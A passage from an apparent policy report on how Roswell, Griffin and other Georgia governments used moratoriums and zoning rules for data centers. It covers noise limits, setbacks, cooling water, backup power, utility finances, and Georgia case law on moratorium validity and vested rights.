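Staff found that data centers elsewhere drew complaints at sound levels between 40 and 59 decibels. Roswell's code forbids only sound above 70 decibels by day and 60 at night. A data center could therefore produce any sound level in the range that drew complaints, at any hour, without violating the code.

Duration explains much of the mismatch. A leaf blower is far louder than 59 decibels, but it runs for a short time. Cooling fans run through the night, when traffic dies down and a steady hum is easiest to hear. Background noise in a quiet suburb may be around 40 decibels at 3 a.m., so a 55-decibel hum would be the main thing a resident heard with the window open.

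The staff's figure of 50 decibels would allow a tenth of the sound energy that the present limits allow at night and a hundredth of what they allow by day. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so each drop of 10 decibels cuts sound energy to a tenth, which most people hear as roughly half as loud.

The new limit would still fall in the middle of the complaint range, so a data center producing 47 decibels could comply and still annoy its neighbors. A limit of 40 decibels would cover almost all of the reported complaints, but it would require a data center near Georgia 400, the highway through Roswell, to be quieter than the road. A limit tied to the existing background noise, such as no more than 5 decibels above it, would suit both quiet and noisy sites better, though the city would have to measure the background before construction.

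The rule would also need to cover the whole facility at full load. Ten identical fans that each produce 50 decibels at a neighbor's window produce 60 together, so a manufacturer's figure for one fan is not enough to show that a facility complies. Doubling the number of machines adds 3 decibels, so a data center that opens half full at 49 decibels could reach 52 once its remaining tenants arrive, and a test on opening day would not detect the violation.

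Noise codes can also understate low hums because they usually use A-weighted decibels, which discount low frequencies to reflect the human ear's lower sensitivity to them. At 125 hertz, roughly the pitch of a transformer's hum, the discount is about 16 decibels, so a meter would record a 66-decibel hum as about 50. Yet low sounds pass through walls and windows more easily than high ones. Some codes add a second limit for low frequencies, and Roswell would have reason to consider one if it adopted the staff's number.

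### How much land a buffer takes

A buffer is the strip of land between a building and its neighbors, and widening it reduces noise mainly by adding distance. A row of trees hides the building but blocks little sound. For a compact source in the open, the sound level falls by 20 × log₁₀(d₂/d₁) decibels as the distance grows from d₁ to d₂, or about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles.

The table applies that formula to equipment that produces 60 decibels at 100 feet, Roswell's current nighttime limit. It also gives the land needed for a square, one-story building of 134,000 square feet with the same setback (the minimum distance from building to lot line) on all four sides.

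| Setback | Sound at the lot line | Land needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 feet | 66 decibels | 5 acres |
| 100 feet | 60 decibels | 7 acres |
| 300 feet | just over 50 decibels | 21 acres |
| 500 feet | 46 decibels | 43 acres |

Meeting the staff's noise limit by distance alone would take about three times as much land as meeting the current limit. Sound walls and quieter fans could reduce the land needed. The formula also overstates how quickly noise fades close to a large building, because noise from a long row of rooftop fans fades more slowly than noise from a single source.

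Staff also looked at the setbacks that industry representatives called reasonable. The industry's view is useful, but a wide setback that fits easily on several hundred acres of former farmland could use up most of a suburban lot in Roswell.

Setbacks are even harder to set for conversions, because an operator that moves into an empty office building cannot move it farther from the houses next door. A wide setback would rule out many of the projects most likely to come to Roswell, but exempting conversions would leave their neighbors with only the noise limit to protect them. A sensible compromise would be to exempt the old building but keep new generators and outdoor cooling units away from homes.

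### Closed-loop cooling

Figures from the region's water planners support the staff's advice on cooling. According to the Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District (2025), a data center with evaporative cooling can use as much as 9 million gallons of water a day, while one with closed-loop cooling typically uses less than 100,000. The District compares a maximum with a typical range and doesn't adjust for facility size, so the comparison exaggerates how much water any one site would save by changing its cooling system. An average 20 MW data center, which uses about 46,000 gallons a day, would already be within the closed-loop range.

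Roswell could require closed-loop cooling in its zoning code. It also runs its own water utility, which could require the same of the sites it serves. The Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District (2026) suggests that utilities consider such a requirement, update their drought plans and tell developers their terms for delivering water. It also recommends agreements that protect the community during droughts. In Roswell, such an agreement might require a data center to cut its water use when residents have to stop watering their lawns.

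A closed-loop rule can make the noise limit harder to meet. Evaporating water removes heat efficiently, so a system without evaporation usually has to blow more air over its coils, with more or faster fans. Roswell can ask for both low water use and low noise, but the operator will probably need larger, slower fans and more space for them. The city would do better to review the cooling and sound plans together than to let separate departments approve them one at a time.

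### Batteries, diesel and runoff

A data center needs uninterrupted power, so most have two backup systems. Batteries take over the moment the grid fails and supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The generators then run until grid power returns.

Lithium-ion batteries are compact, but one damaged cell can overheat the cells around it, release flammable gas and reignite hours after firefighters put out the flames. The diesel is a hazard because of its quantity. A 20 MW data center on full backup power would burn roughly 1,400 gallons an hour, so a two-day supply would come to about 67,000 gallons. A fire department needs to know where an operator keeps the batteries and the diesel before it sends anyone into the building.

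Staff proposed a fire review for data centers above 300,000 square feet or 7.5 MW. The power threshold would apply to far more data centers than the size threshold. At 150 watts per square foot, a data center reaches 7.5 MW at 50,000 square feet. One larger than 300,000 square feet would stay under 7.5 MW only if it averaged less than 25 watts per square foot.

The 7.5 MW threshold is also the boundary between the enterprise and colocation classes, which makes the rule simple to apply. But it would exempt a 5 MW data center with battery rooms on one floor of an office building, with tenants above and below, though ordinary building and fire codes would still apply. The danger depends on the type of battery and who is nearby as well as on total power, so the city might reasonably review every large battery installation.

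Runoff was another concern, because Roswell is in the basin of the Chattahoochee River, which supplies drinking water to much of metro Atlanta. One inch of rain on a 134,000-square-foot roof produces about 83,500 gallons of water. If the site has nowhere to hold it, the water runs quickly into local streams, where it can erode the banks and carry sediment to the river.

That is true of any large roof, and a data center may need less pavement than the alternatives. At one parking space per worker and 300 square feet per space, the 536 office workers in the staff's comparison would need about 161,000 square feet of parking, while the data center's 35 workers would need 10,500. Generator yards and a substation would offset some of the difference. The risk particular to data centers is that leaked fuel, or contaminated water from a battery fire, could reach a storm drain. Double-walled tanks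 and a basin that the operator can close off would address that risk more directly than a general limit on pavement.

### The codes that staff compared

Staff reviewed the codes of Alpharetta, Atlanta, Forsyth County, Milton and South Fulton. Milton, just north of Roswell, had the fewest standards for data centers. The City of Milton announced that its council adopted its own moratorium in June 2026, covering applications from rezonings to business licenses. Milton's short list of standards is weak evidence that a city can manage with few rules, since its council decided to stop and study the matter.

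Atlanta's leaders were also weighing strict new regulations and an end to tax incentives after residents complained about environmental effects (Proctor, 2026, *Atlanta eyes new rules for data centers amid community concerns*). This was in August, four months after Roswell's staff finished their comparison.

DeKalb County's draft would have defined data centers and set minimum standards to limit their effects on land, water and energy. The county's commissioners rejected it on June 23, according to DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment Update*. Roswell had extended its moratorium for the second time the day before. The commissioners voted on the whole amendment, so the rejection is little evidence of whether the size classes that Roswell borrowed were sound. But it left Roswell without an example in DeKalb of how those classes work in practice.

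Neighboring codes were also worth reading because a developer that finds Roswell too strict can try Alpharetta or Milton, and its generators and fans may still be only a few miles away. Roswell would then get none of the property tax, while any effect on the shared power grid and river basin would remain.

The regional water district's guidance overlaps heavily with the staff's list. It advises local governments to require buffers, plan for fires, manage stormwater and consider noise ordinances. It also suggests lighting rules, which matter to neighbors of a building that operates all night.

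### The warehouse amendment

On May 11, while the city was still preparing its data center rules, the Roswell council approved a text amendment on warehouses on first reading. Citizen Portal's *Roswell council advances multiple Unified Development Code changes* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the meeting, reports that the amendment distinguishes warehouses from data centers. The amendment would make warehouses a conditional use in the city's industrial-flex (IX) district and limit most standalone warehouses to 25,000 square feet. Warehouses tied to manufacturing that creates jobs could be larger.

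The amendment would make it much harder for a developer to present a data center as a kind of warehouse. Even a developer who succeeded would gain little in an IX district, because the project would still need a council vote and would normally be limited to 25,000 square feet. At 150 watts per square foot, a building that size could support less than 4 MW.

Its stated purpose was to protect land for employment. At the staff's ratios, a 25,000-square-foot data center would employ about seven people, compared with 25 for a warehouse of the same size, the use the council wanted to restrict. If the council followed the same reasoning, its rules for data centers in IX would be at least as strict as those for warehouses, unless it decided that the extra property tax made up for having fewer jobs.

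Council members debating the package, which also covered horse stables and parking, disagreed about how to change the zoning rules. Several thought text amendments were fairer because they apply to the whole city. Others wanted clearer notice to owners, or separate rezonings for individual parcels. The same disagreement could easily arise over data centers, since a text amendment can change what hundreds of owners may do with their land even if none of them applied for a change.

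The May vote was only a first reading, and no final vote on the warehouse amendment is confirmed.

### The data center amendment

The Planning Commission discussed data centers in May without voting, according to Threecap's *Planning Commission Meeting*, a summary of the minutes. The amendment came before the commissioners on June 4, and they postponed it to June 16. The summary of the June 4 minutes describes the amendment only as establishing "Data Center as a Use" in the development code. Because the summary gives no decibel limit, setback or size class, it is uncertain how much of the staff's advice the amendment contained.

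Hoodline reported that staff were still drafting language for the code in early June, so the wording may not have been finished. If it wasn't, the commission had good reason to wait, because listing data centers as a use before the standards were ready could have let applicants in with few restrictions.

The amendment was due back before the commission on June 16, but the result of that meeting is unconfirmed. The council's agenda six days later, as summarized in *Mayor and Council*, included the moratorium extension but no data center ordinance.

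As of early December 2026, no later vote on the amendment by the commission or the council has been confirmed. Unless the council has since acted, the staff's recommendations have no legal force, and Roswell's noise limits remain 70 decibels by day and 60 at night.

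## Griffin's 180-day moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining

Griffin's seven-member Board of Commissioners, its equivalent of a city council, passed the moratorium on January 13, 2026, without a dissenting vote. By May 26 the board had approved zoning amendments for data centers, while Roswell's amendment was still with its Planning Commission. Griffin also had a financial interest that Roswell lacked, because it runs its own electric utility and might sell power to any data center it allowed.

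### What the resolution stopped

The moratorium applied to "technological facilities." WSB-TV (2026) reported that it blocked permits as well as applications, so a developer whose land already had suitable zoning would apparently have had to wait too. The report names data centers and cryptocurrency mines as examples but gives no full definition, minimum size or exemptions. It is therefore unclear whether the moratorium covered a hospital adding a server room or an existing business expanding one.

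Griffin probably borrowed the term "technological facilities" from the state. In December 2025, Georgia updated its process for Developments of Regional Impact to include that category, which covers data centers, according to 41NBC's *As data centers eye Monroe County, officials look to other communities*. A month later, Griffin used the same category for projects it would not consider.

The 180 days ran to Sunday, July 12. During that time planning staff were to study the city's code, look at how other governments in metro Atlanta had handled data centers and recommend changes. The city said the work would address power, water, noise and traffic.

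Traffic is a concern mainly during construction, which can bring heavy trucks for a year or more, because a finished data center employs few people. Griffin residents were already asking the city to ban engine braking, a loud method trucks use to slow down.

### Why Griffin included cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency miners run computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to a currency's public ledger. In Bitcoin, each machine makes trillions of guesses a second at a number that passes a mathematical test. The first miner to find one earns new coins. The test gets harder as more machines join, so miners compete largely by finding cheaper electricity.

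A cryptocurrency mine looks much like a data center from the street and has similar needs for power and cooling, but it is generally cheaper and quicker to build. A miner loses only some income when the power fails, so it can do without most of the batteries and diesel generators that a data center needs. Some miners put their machines in shipping containers and cool them with rows of fans, which can be very loud.

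The published reasons for Griffin's moratorium discuss data centers and mining together and do not explain why it includes mining. The most likely reason is that a pause on data centers alone would have left a loophole. A miner could have argued that its building was not a data center because it stored no data for customers. An operator could also have won approval for a cryptocurrency mine and later replaced the mining machines with AI servers, as some mining companies have done elsewhere.

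Other Georgia governments had already dealt with data centers and cryptocurrency mining together. Baldwin, in northeast Georgia, approved a single project as both a data center and a cryptocurrency mine, according to Now Georgia's *Precision Digital clears hurdle, Baldwin Council approves special use permit*. In south Georgia, the City of Adel (2024) paused "crypto and data mining" in August 2023 and had extended the moratorium several times by June 2024.

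A draft ordinance from Toombs County (2026), in south Georgia, shows one way to regulate cryptocurrency mines that convert to AI data centers. It covers mines and data centers together and exempts existing operations until they replace, alter or expand what they have. A miner that replaced its machines with AI servers would probably have to meet the new standards.

### Whether a project prompted the vote

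There is no sign that anyone had applied to build a data center inside Griffin before the vote. *Georgia Moratoria* lists no confirmed project in the city. The city's planning board met the evening before the vote, and its only new business was a personal care home for up to six adults (City of Griffin, 2026).

By contrast, GatherGov's *Real Estate Developments in Griffin, GA* (2026), a commercial tracker that uses AI to analyze meeting records, described a "surge in data center interest" as of March 1 and listed two data centers as stopped by the moratorium. One, on High Falls Road, had an estimated size of 200 MW. The other, at Green Valley, had no size listed, and concerns about it included flight paths. The tracker named no applicant for either.

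Both accounts could be correct, since companies had probably approached the city about electricity without applying to build. Developers usually ask a utility about power before they file a zoning application. The tracker lists power load as an issue at both sites and describes the city's electric director, Jennifer Freeman, as a central figure in data center negotiations. Such inquiries would also fit the Georgia Municipal Association's report that developers were scouting Griffin by May 2025.

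The High Falls Road site may not be under the city's zoning. On January 12, the Spalding County Planning Commission (2026) had a request on its agenda for a building height variance on about 90 acres at High Falls Road and Arthur K. Bolton Parkway. The project isn't described as a data center on the agenda, so the request may be unrelated to the tracker's entry.

The county's agenda that evening included one specific data center proposal, a campus of about 190 acres on Jackson Road. The county commission meets in Griffin, where city officials voted for their moratorium the next day. No published account connects the proposal to the moratorium, but the campus was a nearby example of what developers wanted to build.

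### Who would supply the electricity

Griffin owns its electric, water and wastewater systems, according to a community profile from the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia (MEAG Power, 2020). MEAG Power is a public body that owns shares in power plants and supplies electricity to 49 member communities. Griffin buys electricity from MEAG Power and sells it to local homes and businesses. The profile placed the city's utility rates among the lowest 20% in the state.

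The city's leaders are closely involved with the authority. Griffin's mayor, five other members of its Board of Commissioners and its electric director were on the attendance list for the 2024 summit of MEAG Power (2024). The board approves spending on the city's electric system, so its seven members would consider a data center both as representatives of the neighbors and as owners of the utility that might serve it.

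Georgia law generally gives a new customer with a load of at least 900 kilowatts a one-time choice of electricity supplier, so a data center in Griffin would not necessarily buy its power from the city. If it chose Georgia Power, Griffin would still get the noise and the property tax, but no revenue from the data center's electricity use.

The table shows how a data center could affect Griffin's city utility if one were built there. The figures are based on a data center running at full load all year and paying 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a round number used for illustration. The household figures use the Roswell staff's ratio.

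| Size | Households with the same demand | Electricity used in a year | City's annual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 14,900 | 175 million kWh | $10.5 million |
| 50 MW | 37,300 | 438 million kWh | $26 million |
| 200 MW | 149,200 | 1.75 billion kWh | $105 million |

Griffin has roughly 9,200 households, if its 23,000 residents average 2.5 per household. At the same ratio, those households together need about 12 MW. Even the 20 MW data center would use more electricity than all the city's homes combined, and the 200 MW one would use about 16 times as much as those homes.

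The city would spend most of the $105 million on power. If it kept a fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, it would earn about $3.5 million a year, which would help its budget. GatherGov's *Griffin, Georgia Development News* (2026) reported in June that the city expected to use $11.6 million of general fund reserves to balance its budget, and that the city manager wanted decisions on how much one city fund should subsidize another.

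### Who pays if the data center leaves

MEAG Power tells its members that data centers can bring significant revenue from taxes and electricity sales with little effect on schools and traffic. It also warns that a data center may use less power than expected or end its service early. A cryptocurrency mine adds another risk because its income depends on the price of the currency it mines. Bitcoin's rules also halve miners' reward of new coins about every four years, most recently in April 2024.

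Suppose Griffin signed long-term contracts to supply the 200 MW data center, and $60 million of the annual cost was for power plants and lines the city had to pay for whether or not it used them. If the data center closed, that cost would be about $6,500 a year for each household in Griffin. Households would bear less than that, since businesses would share the cost and the city could resell some of the power, but the city's total loss could still be far more than the $3.5 million a year it had been earning.

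The Georgia Public Service Commission (2025) has a billing rule that protects other customers from the cost of serving loads above 100 MW, but it applies to contracts with Georgia Power and would not help Griffin. The city would have to write its own protections into its contract, such as a minimum monthly payment, a deposit large enough to cover several years of fixed costs, or payment for a new substation before construction.

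The city may already be moving that way. GatherGov found that large infrastructure projects in Griffin increasingly involved upfront contributions and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer pays for an agreed amount even if it uses less. These contracts protect the city only if the company that signs them can pay. Developers often set up a separate company for each project, so Griffin would want a guarantee from the parent company or the tenant.

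Sharing the load with other cities would also reduce the risk. MEAG Power says its members have received requests for 50 MW to 1,000 MW, which it considers a significant risk for one city. It suggests that several cities build new generation together. If ten cities divided the 200 MW equally and the customer left, Griffin would be responsible for 20 MW, which is still more than its households use.

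The tracker lists an approved power transfer between MEAG members for a 10 MW load in Crisp County, in south Georgia, so members can evidently help one another with loads of that size. A 200 MW data center would be 20 times as large, and Griffin would almost certainly have to find new supplies for it.

### What the city charges for water

Griffin has been raising the fees it charges large new water users to connect. GatherGov lists an industrial user in neighboring Butts County that is apparently a potential customer of Griffin's water system. The user would need 2.5 million gallons a day and owe a capacity fee of about $15 million, or $6 per gallon of daily demand.

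At the same rate, a 200 MW data center with average on-site water use would need about 456,000 gallons a day and owe $2.7 million. One with closed-loop cooling that needed less than 100,000 gallons a day would owe less than $600,000. The difference gives a developer some reason to choose closed-loop cooling, but it is small compared with the cost of building a data center that size, which would probably be billions of dollars, so a written requirement would be more reliable than the fee.

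Wastewater could be harder to accommodate. Evaporative cooling leaves minerals in the remaining water, so operators have to flush some of it into a sewer to prevent buildup. Parts of Griffin's sewer system already overflow repeatedly, and after public criticism the city committed $20 million in bond money to repairs.

### What Spalding County did

Griffin's moratorium did not apply outside the city limits, where Spalding County controls zoning. The county took up an amendment to its zoning definitions for data centers in October 2024, fifteen months before the city's vote (Spalding County, 2024).

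On July 24, 2025, county commissioners unanimously approved the first reading of stricter standards, according to Citizen Portal's *Board OKs first reading of data‑center zoning changes* (2025), an AI-generated summary. The draft required closed-loop cooling, noise studies and a plan for removing the facility at the end of its life. Developers would also have to show that utilities could supply enough water, sewer service, natural gas and electricity.

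Stephen Jones, a lawyer at the hearing, asked the county to accept the electricity statement later, when a developer applies for a land disturbance permit. Power companies often don't sign final agreements while a site is still being rezoned. The county agreed to clarify that developers could submit utility letters and noise studies at the permit stage. This is practical for developers, but commissioners may have to vote on a rezoning before they know how loud the data center will be or whether it can get power. Griffin could ask its own electric department about power supply before the vote, at least for projects that plan to buy from the city.

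County officials were more openly interested in tax revenue than Roswell's council had been. Commissioner Flowers Taylor said data centers could bring in far more tax than warehouses if the county held companies to strict conditions, according to Citizen Portal's *County manager and commissioners defend strict data center rules*. Officials said they would use those conditions as bargaining points with developers.

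The Jackson Road campus tested that approach. Its owner, Wallace Jackson, LLC, asked the county to rezone the land to a lighter manufacturing district. It also requested a special exception for the campus and a variance from a rule that keeps data centers out of certain watershed and wetland protection districts.

On February 2, 2026, twenty days after Griffin's vote, county commissioners approved the rezoning 4–0. According to Citizen Portal, staff confirmed that the ordinance included the conditions agreed earlier. The agenda item also covered the special exception and the variance, so the commissioners apparently waived the rule on protected land for this project. Without the text of the conditions, it is hard to say what the county got in return.

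The approval showed the limits of a city moratorium. Like Roswell, Griffin could be affected by a campus outside its borders without collecting property tax from it. Griffin could still earn money by supplying such a campus with electricity or water, but there is no confirmation that it will supply either to Jackson Road.

### Griffin's new rules

The city commissioners discussed a draft amendment on April 28, 105 days into the moratorium. It would require special use permits and development agreements for data centers and set environmental and operational standards, according to Govly's *City of Griffin Board of Commissioners' Workshop April 28, 2026* (2026).

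When the board votes on a special use, Griffin's code requires that the project have a large enough lot and not harm neighboring property or the neighborhood's health, safety and welfare. Those tests are broad, so decisions on data centers depend largely on the more specific standards for them. The available summaries of the city's meetings give no noise limit, setback or size threshold.

The development agreement may be the more useful tool in Griffin. This contract between the city and the developer can include terms that don't fit easily in a zoning code, such as who pays for a substation or how quickly the project can expand. Because Griffin owns the utilities, it could negotiate those terms alongside the ones for electricity and water.

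Griffin's experience with personal care homes suggests that it may have to revise its data center rules later. The city began requiring special use permits for such homes after it found residents living in poor conditions. About three years later, staff discovered that the city's occupancy limit kept operators from getting a state license, and the planning board recommended removing the limit. Data center standards could create a similar problem if, for example, the city set a noise limit that no available cooling system could meet.

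Govly's *City of Griffin Board of Commissioners' Meeting May 26, 2026* (2026) reported that the commissioners approved zoning amendments on May 26 that regulate data centers through special use permits. That was 133 days after the moratorium began. The summary doesn't mention cryptocurrency mining, so it is unclear whether the new rules cover it or whether mining went back to being a use the code doesn't list.

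It is also unclear whether the May vote was final. Griffin's staff attorney, Kelsey Carden, told the planning board in October 2025 that state law treats any amendment to the development code as a type of rezoning. The city drafted a rezoning for a shop on East Broadway Street to take effect after a single reading, and the commissioners were due to consider it in April. If the city used the same procedure for data centers, the May 26 vote was final. But GatherGov says amendments to the code need more than one reading, in which case the commissioners would have had to vote again. They had regular meetings on June 9 and June 23, before the moratorium was due to end.

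The commissioners also held a specially called meeting on July 9, three days before the moratorium's end date. GatherGov lists the meeting but not its subject. There is no confirmation that the city extended the moratorium, and it would have had little reason to if the new rules were already in force. As of early December 2026, there are no known applications for a data center under those rules.

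## Why the cities paused a use their codes did not allow

Roswell and Griffin both stopped taking applications for data centers, a use their codes, as written, already did not allow. Roswell's code prohibits any use it doesn't list, unless the Zoning Director finds that the use resembles a listed one. Griffin's code did not "specifically allow" technological facilities, which *Georgia Moratoria* gives as the reason for the city's pause.

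In February 2026, Bulloch County, in southeast Georgia, also paused data centers although its code didn't list them as permitted or conditional uses. Its commissioners wanted time to decide whether to prohibit or regulate them. A rule against unlisted uses protects a city less than it seems to, mainly because a developer can argue that its building fits a listed use.

### Warehouse or office

A developer can describe a data center as a warehouse for servers, or as an office where a company processes data. If the director agrees and the district allows that use by right, the project never goes to the council. Griffin's wording left even more room for this argument, because a code that doesn't specifically allow data centers may still have a broad industrial category that covers them.

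Other Georgia cities have faced such overlaps. Statesboro's council rezoned 27 acres to "office" in August 2026 at the request of data center developers, and opponents sued to reverse the decision, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Action on data center special permit frozen by lawsuit, says city attorney* (2026). Covington adopted its pause partly out of concern that its industrial zones already allowed data centers by right. Savannah drafted its moratorium to cover newly built data centers that use at least 10 MW and the conversion of any warehouse of 200,000 square feet or more into a data center, regardless of power use.

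Roswell's director could refuse to classify a data center as a warehouse, and the code's twelve criteria offer good grounds for doing so. But the developer could appeal, and Georgia courts generally read unclear zoning language in the owner's favor. During a moratorium, staff don't accept the application, so the director makes no decision that the developer could appeal.

Hearing applications before writing standards would also be risky. Georgia courts have repeatedly ruled for landowners when a code gave officials discretion but no criteria for using it. The Georgia Court of Appeals' *Carson v. Brown* (2023) lists several of these rulings, including a 1988 case in which landowners won approval for a landfill because DeKalb County's ordinance had no guidelines for the decision. A refusal under specific standards for data centers would be easier to defend than one under Griffin's broad tests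 for special uses.

Stopping rezoning requests is a weaker reason for a moratorium. If no district lists data centers, rezoning a parcel doesn't help a developer unless the developer can also pass the building off as a listed use. The council can also deny the request. State law then bars it from considering the same property again for at least six months, according to Greene County's *GA Zoning Procedures Act*, an older copy of the statute. Roswell's code makes the applicant wait a year.

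### What a developer gains by filing early

The Supreme Court of Georgia, in *Brown et al. v. Carson et al.* (2022), listed four things on which a landowner can base a vested right despite a change in zoning:

- a building permit or other permit that the government has issued
- the law in force when the owner properly files a permit application
- a development plan that officials have approved, formally or informally
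- an official assurance that a building permit will probably issue

The rule on filed applications matters most to a city that is rewriting its code. A developer that applies in March can insist on a decision under March's code, even if the council changes it in April. But if March's code prohibits data centers, applying early helps only if the developer can reasonably argue that the code allows the project as another use. In Roswell and Griffin, the risk from vested rights therefore depended on the strength of the argument that a data center was a kind of warehouse.

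In 2011, the state's highest court required several of Roswell's neighbors to permit billboards because of old applications. The ruling covered Sandy Springs, Milton, Johns Creek and part of Alpharetta. Rough Draft Atlanta (2011) reported that Sandy Springs could get as many as 17 billboards, most of them along Roswell Road, where the city was trying to revive its downtown.

A developer who spends money but has not filed an application has much less protection. In March 2016, E. Howard Carson asked Tom Brown, the planning director of Forsyth County, north of Atlanta, whether the code allowed 9,000-square-foot lots on a site of about 17 acres. Brown said it did. Carson bought the land, planned 42 lots and, by his own account, spent more than $83,000 on plans, studies and appraisals. That August, before he had applied for a permit to grade the land, the county stopped accepting applications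 for lots that small.

The Supreme Court of Georgia ruled that Carson had no vested right. Brown had described the current zoning, which Carson could have looked up, and had not said that Carson would probably get a permit. Buying the land did not create a right either. A data center company that buys a site in Roswell and discusses it with staff would be in much the same position, unless someone at the city assures it of a permit. In a footnote, the court questioned whether such assurances fit with a state law that prevents officials from binding the public when they exceed their powers.

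Courts elsewhere may give more weight to what a developer has already spent. A North Carolina judge exempted a developer from Chatham County's one-year moratorium after the developer had spent $11 million planning a 750 MW project, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. That decision applied North Carolina law and does not bind Georgia courts.

### The power to pause, and when a hearing comes first

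Georgia cities base moratoriums on several general powers. Home rule lets a city pass ordinances on local matters that state law doesn't already cover. The police power lets it protect public health, safety and welfare, and the state constitution gives it the power to zone. Savannah cites all three in its draft. The city also states there that it is not trying to regulate power generation or transmission, because using a moratorium to control an electric utility could conflict with state regulation.

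The Zoning Procedures Law requires a local government to hold a public hearing before making a "zoning decision," and to advertise the hearing 15 to 45 days ahead. The law defines a zoning decision as final legislative action that results in, for example, a new zoning ordinance or a change to an existing one. If a moratorium counted as a zoning decision, a city would have to announce it at least 15 days ahead, giving developers two weeks to file applications before the vote.

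Roswell was a party to the main case on this question. In November 1999, a trial court struck down the city's sign ordinance as unconstitutional. The city council responded with a moratorium on applications for signs larger than 128 square feet or taller than 12 feet, to last until January 1, 2000, unless the council repealed it sooner. Outdoor Systems, a billboard company, filed four applications during the moratorium and sued when the city didn't grant them. The trial court ruled for the company because Roswell had not given the notice the law requires for zoning decisions.

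The Supreme Court of Georgia reversed that ruling in *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc.* (2001). The majority held that a brief pause didn't need a hearing because it was an interim step, not final legislative action. Roswell had adopted the moratorium in response to a court order, and it was temporary and applied only to large signs. The majority also thought a hearing would be more useful once the city had rules to discuss, and Roswell had held one on its proposed sign rules that December.

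Justice Benham agreed with the result but accused the majority of inventing an exemption. In his view, zoning means treating districts differently, so a moratorium that applied equally across the city was not zoning. Justice Carley dissented, arguing that the moratorium was final for anyone who wanted to use the rules it suspended, and that owners were entitled to notice before losing that chance. His objection is stronger the longer a moratorium lasts.

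Carson's dispute with Forsyth County concerned a moratorium that the county had extended. The county adopted an emergency pause on August 9, 2016, held an advertised hearing on September 1 and voted that day to continue the pause until December 7. Carson applied on September 7, and staff returned his application two days later. The trial judge found the August measure invalid but upheld the September resolution. The Georgia Court of Appeals also upheld the September resolution and did not decide whether the August measure was valid. Because the county had followed the proper steps on September 1, the moratorium was in force when Carson applied, even if the August measure was invalid.

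| Moratorium | Length | Hearing on the moratorium | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roswell, billboards, 1999 | About one month | None | Valid |
| Forsyth County, small lots, 2016 | 120 days in all | Before the extension | Valid from September 1 |
| Roswell, data centers, 2026 | 251 days to September 20 | Unconfirmed | None known |
| Griffin, technological facilities, 2026 | 180 days | Unconfirmed | None known |

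Roswell's initial 90-day moratorium in 2026 was three times as long as its billboard moratorium, and no court had struck down its code. A court would probably still accept it because it covered only one kind of use while staff prepared rules for that use. Griffin's 180-day moratorium, adopted in a single vote, is harder to justify under the 2001 ruling if the city held no advertised hearing. Benham's reasoning would protect both cities regardless of how long their moratoriums were, but no other justice joined his opinion.

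A city can reduce the risk by enacting a short emergency pause for the weeks it needs to advertise a hearing. Milton's council enacted a 30-day moratorium in June 2026, with the option to extend it in July, according to the City of Milton's *Council enacts 30-day moratorium on data center-related applications* (2026). Savannah's draft calls for a hearing before the moratorium begins and requires any extension to follow the Zoning Procedures Law. Roswell's extensions in March and June would be easier to defend if the council held advertised hearings on them.

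Applications already on file need separate treatment. Forsyth County exempted those it had received before August 9. Adel also exempted earlier applications when it adopted a new 180-day moratorium in July 2026. Savannah's draft would put pending applications on hold but preserve their filing dates. An exemption is safer for the city because an applicant that has filed properly has the strongest claim to a decision under the old rules.

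Hardship exceptions can create a problem if they leave too much to officials' discretion. In Savannah, an applicant would have to prove, among other things, that the moratorium left its property with no economically viable use. Adel's council may also grant relief when unspecified "other circumstances" justify it, according to the resolution in WWALS's *Adel, GA, Datacenter Moratorium 2026-07-06* (2026). A developer that Adel turned down could argue that this wording gives the council discretion without standards.

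No known Georgia ruling from 2025 or 2026 addresses whether a data center moratorium is valid. In California, a judge ruled against Imperial County's emergency moratorium because the county hadn't shown a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). Roswell also called its pause an emergency measure, and it would have had trouble meeting that test without a pending project. The Georgia court did not require such proof in 2001, although the city in that case had an obvious reason to act quickly because it had lost its sign rules.

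Developers' lawsuits have had mixed results elsewhere. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Hill County, Texas, dropped its moratorium after two weeks when a developer sued for $100 million, and adopted a checklist for data center developers. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a challenge to another moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer can file again.

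### Jones County's missed notice

Jones County, near Macon, adopted rules on September 16, 2025, that limited data centers to certain commercial properties and banned cryptocurrency facilities. Soon afterward, a developer asked to rezone more than 600 acres of farmland for a data center, then withdrew the request after residents objected.

On November 4 the commissioners rescinded the rules because the county had not advertised the hearing early enough. Commissioner Sam Kitchens said the error could have exposed the county to lawsuits from developers, according to GPB (2025). If the developer with the 600 acres had stayed and sued, the county would have had to defend rules that its own officials doubted were valid.

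Jones County adopted a 90-day moratorium and started over. With the moratorium due to end in late January, the county scheduled a planning commission review for January 12, 2026, and a final vote four days later. Some residents called this too fast and began raising money for legal help, according to 41NBC's *Jones County residents raise concerns as data center moratorium nears end*. The commissioners passed the new rules 5–0. The county's attorney said the rules would not allow data centers "as of right," but some residents had wanted a moratorium instead, according to Georgia CEO's *Jones County Commissioners Approve New Data Center Text Amendment Amid Tension* (2026).

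Residents then sued to have the new rules declared void. They allege that the county violated the Zoning Procedures Law, its own development code and their right to due process, and that the hearings were "shams" to approve a decision already made, according to 41NBC's *Jones County residents file lawsuit challenging M-2 data center ordinance* (2026). No ruling is confirmed. If the residents win, the county could return to its older code. That code may not protect them any better unless the commissioners adopt another moratorium while rewriting the rules.

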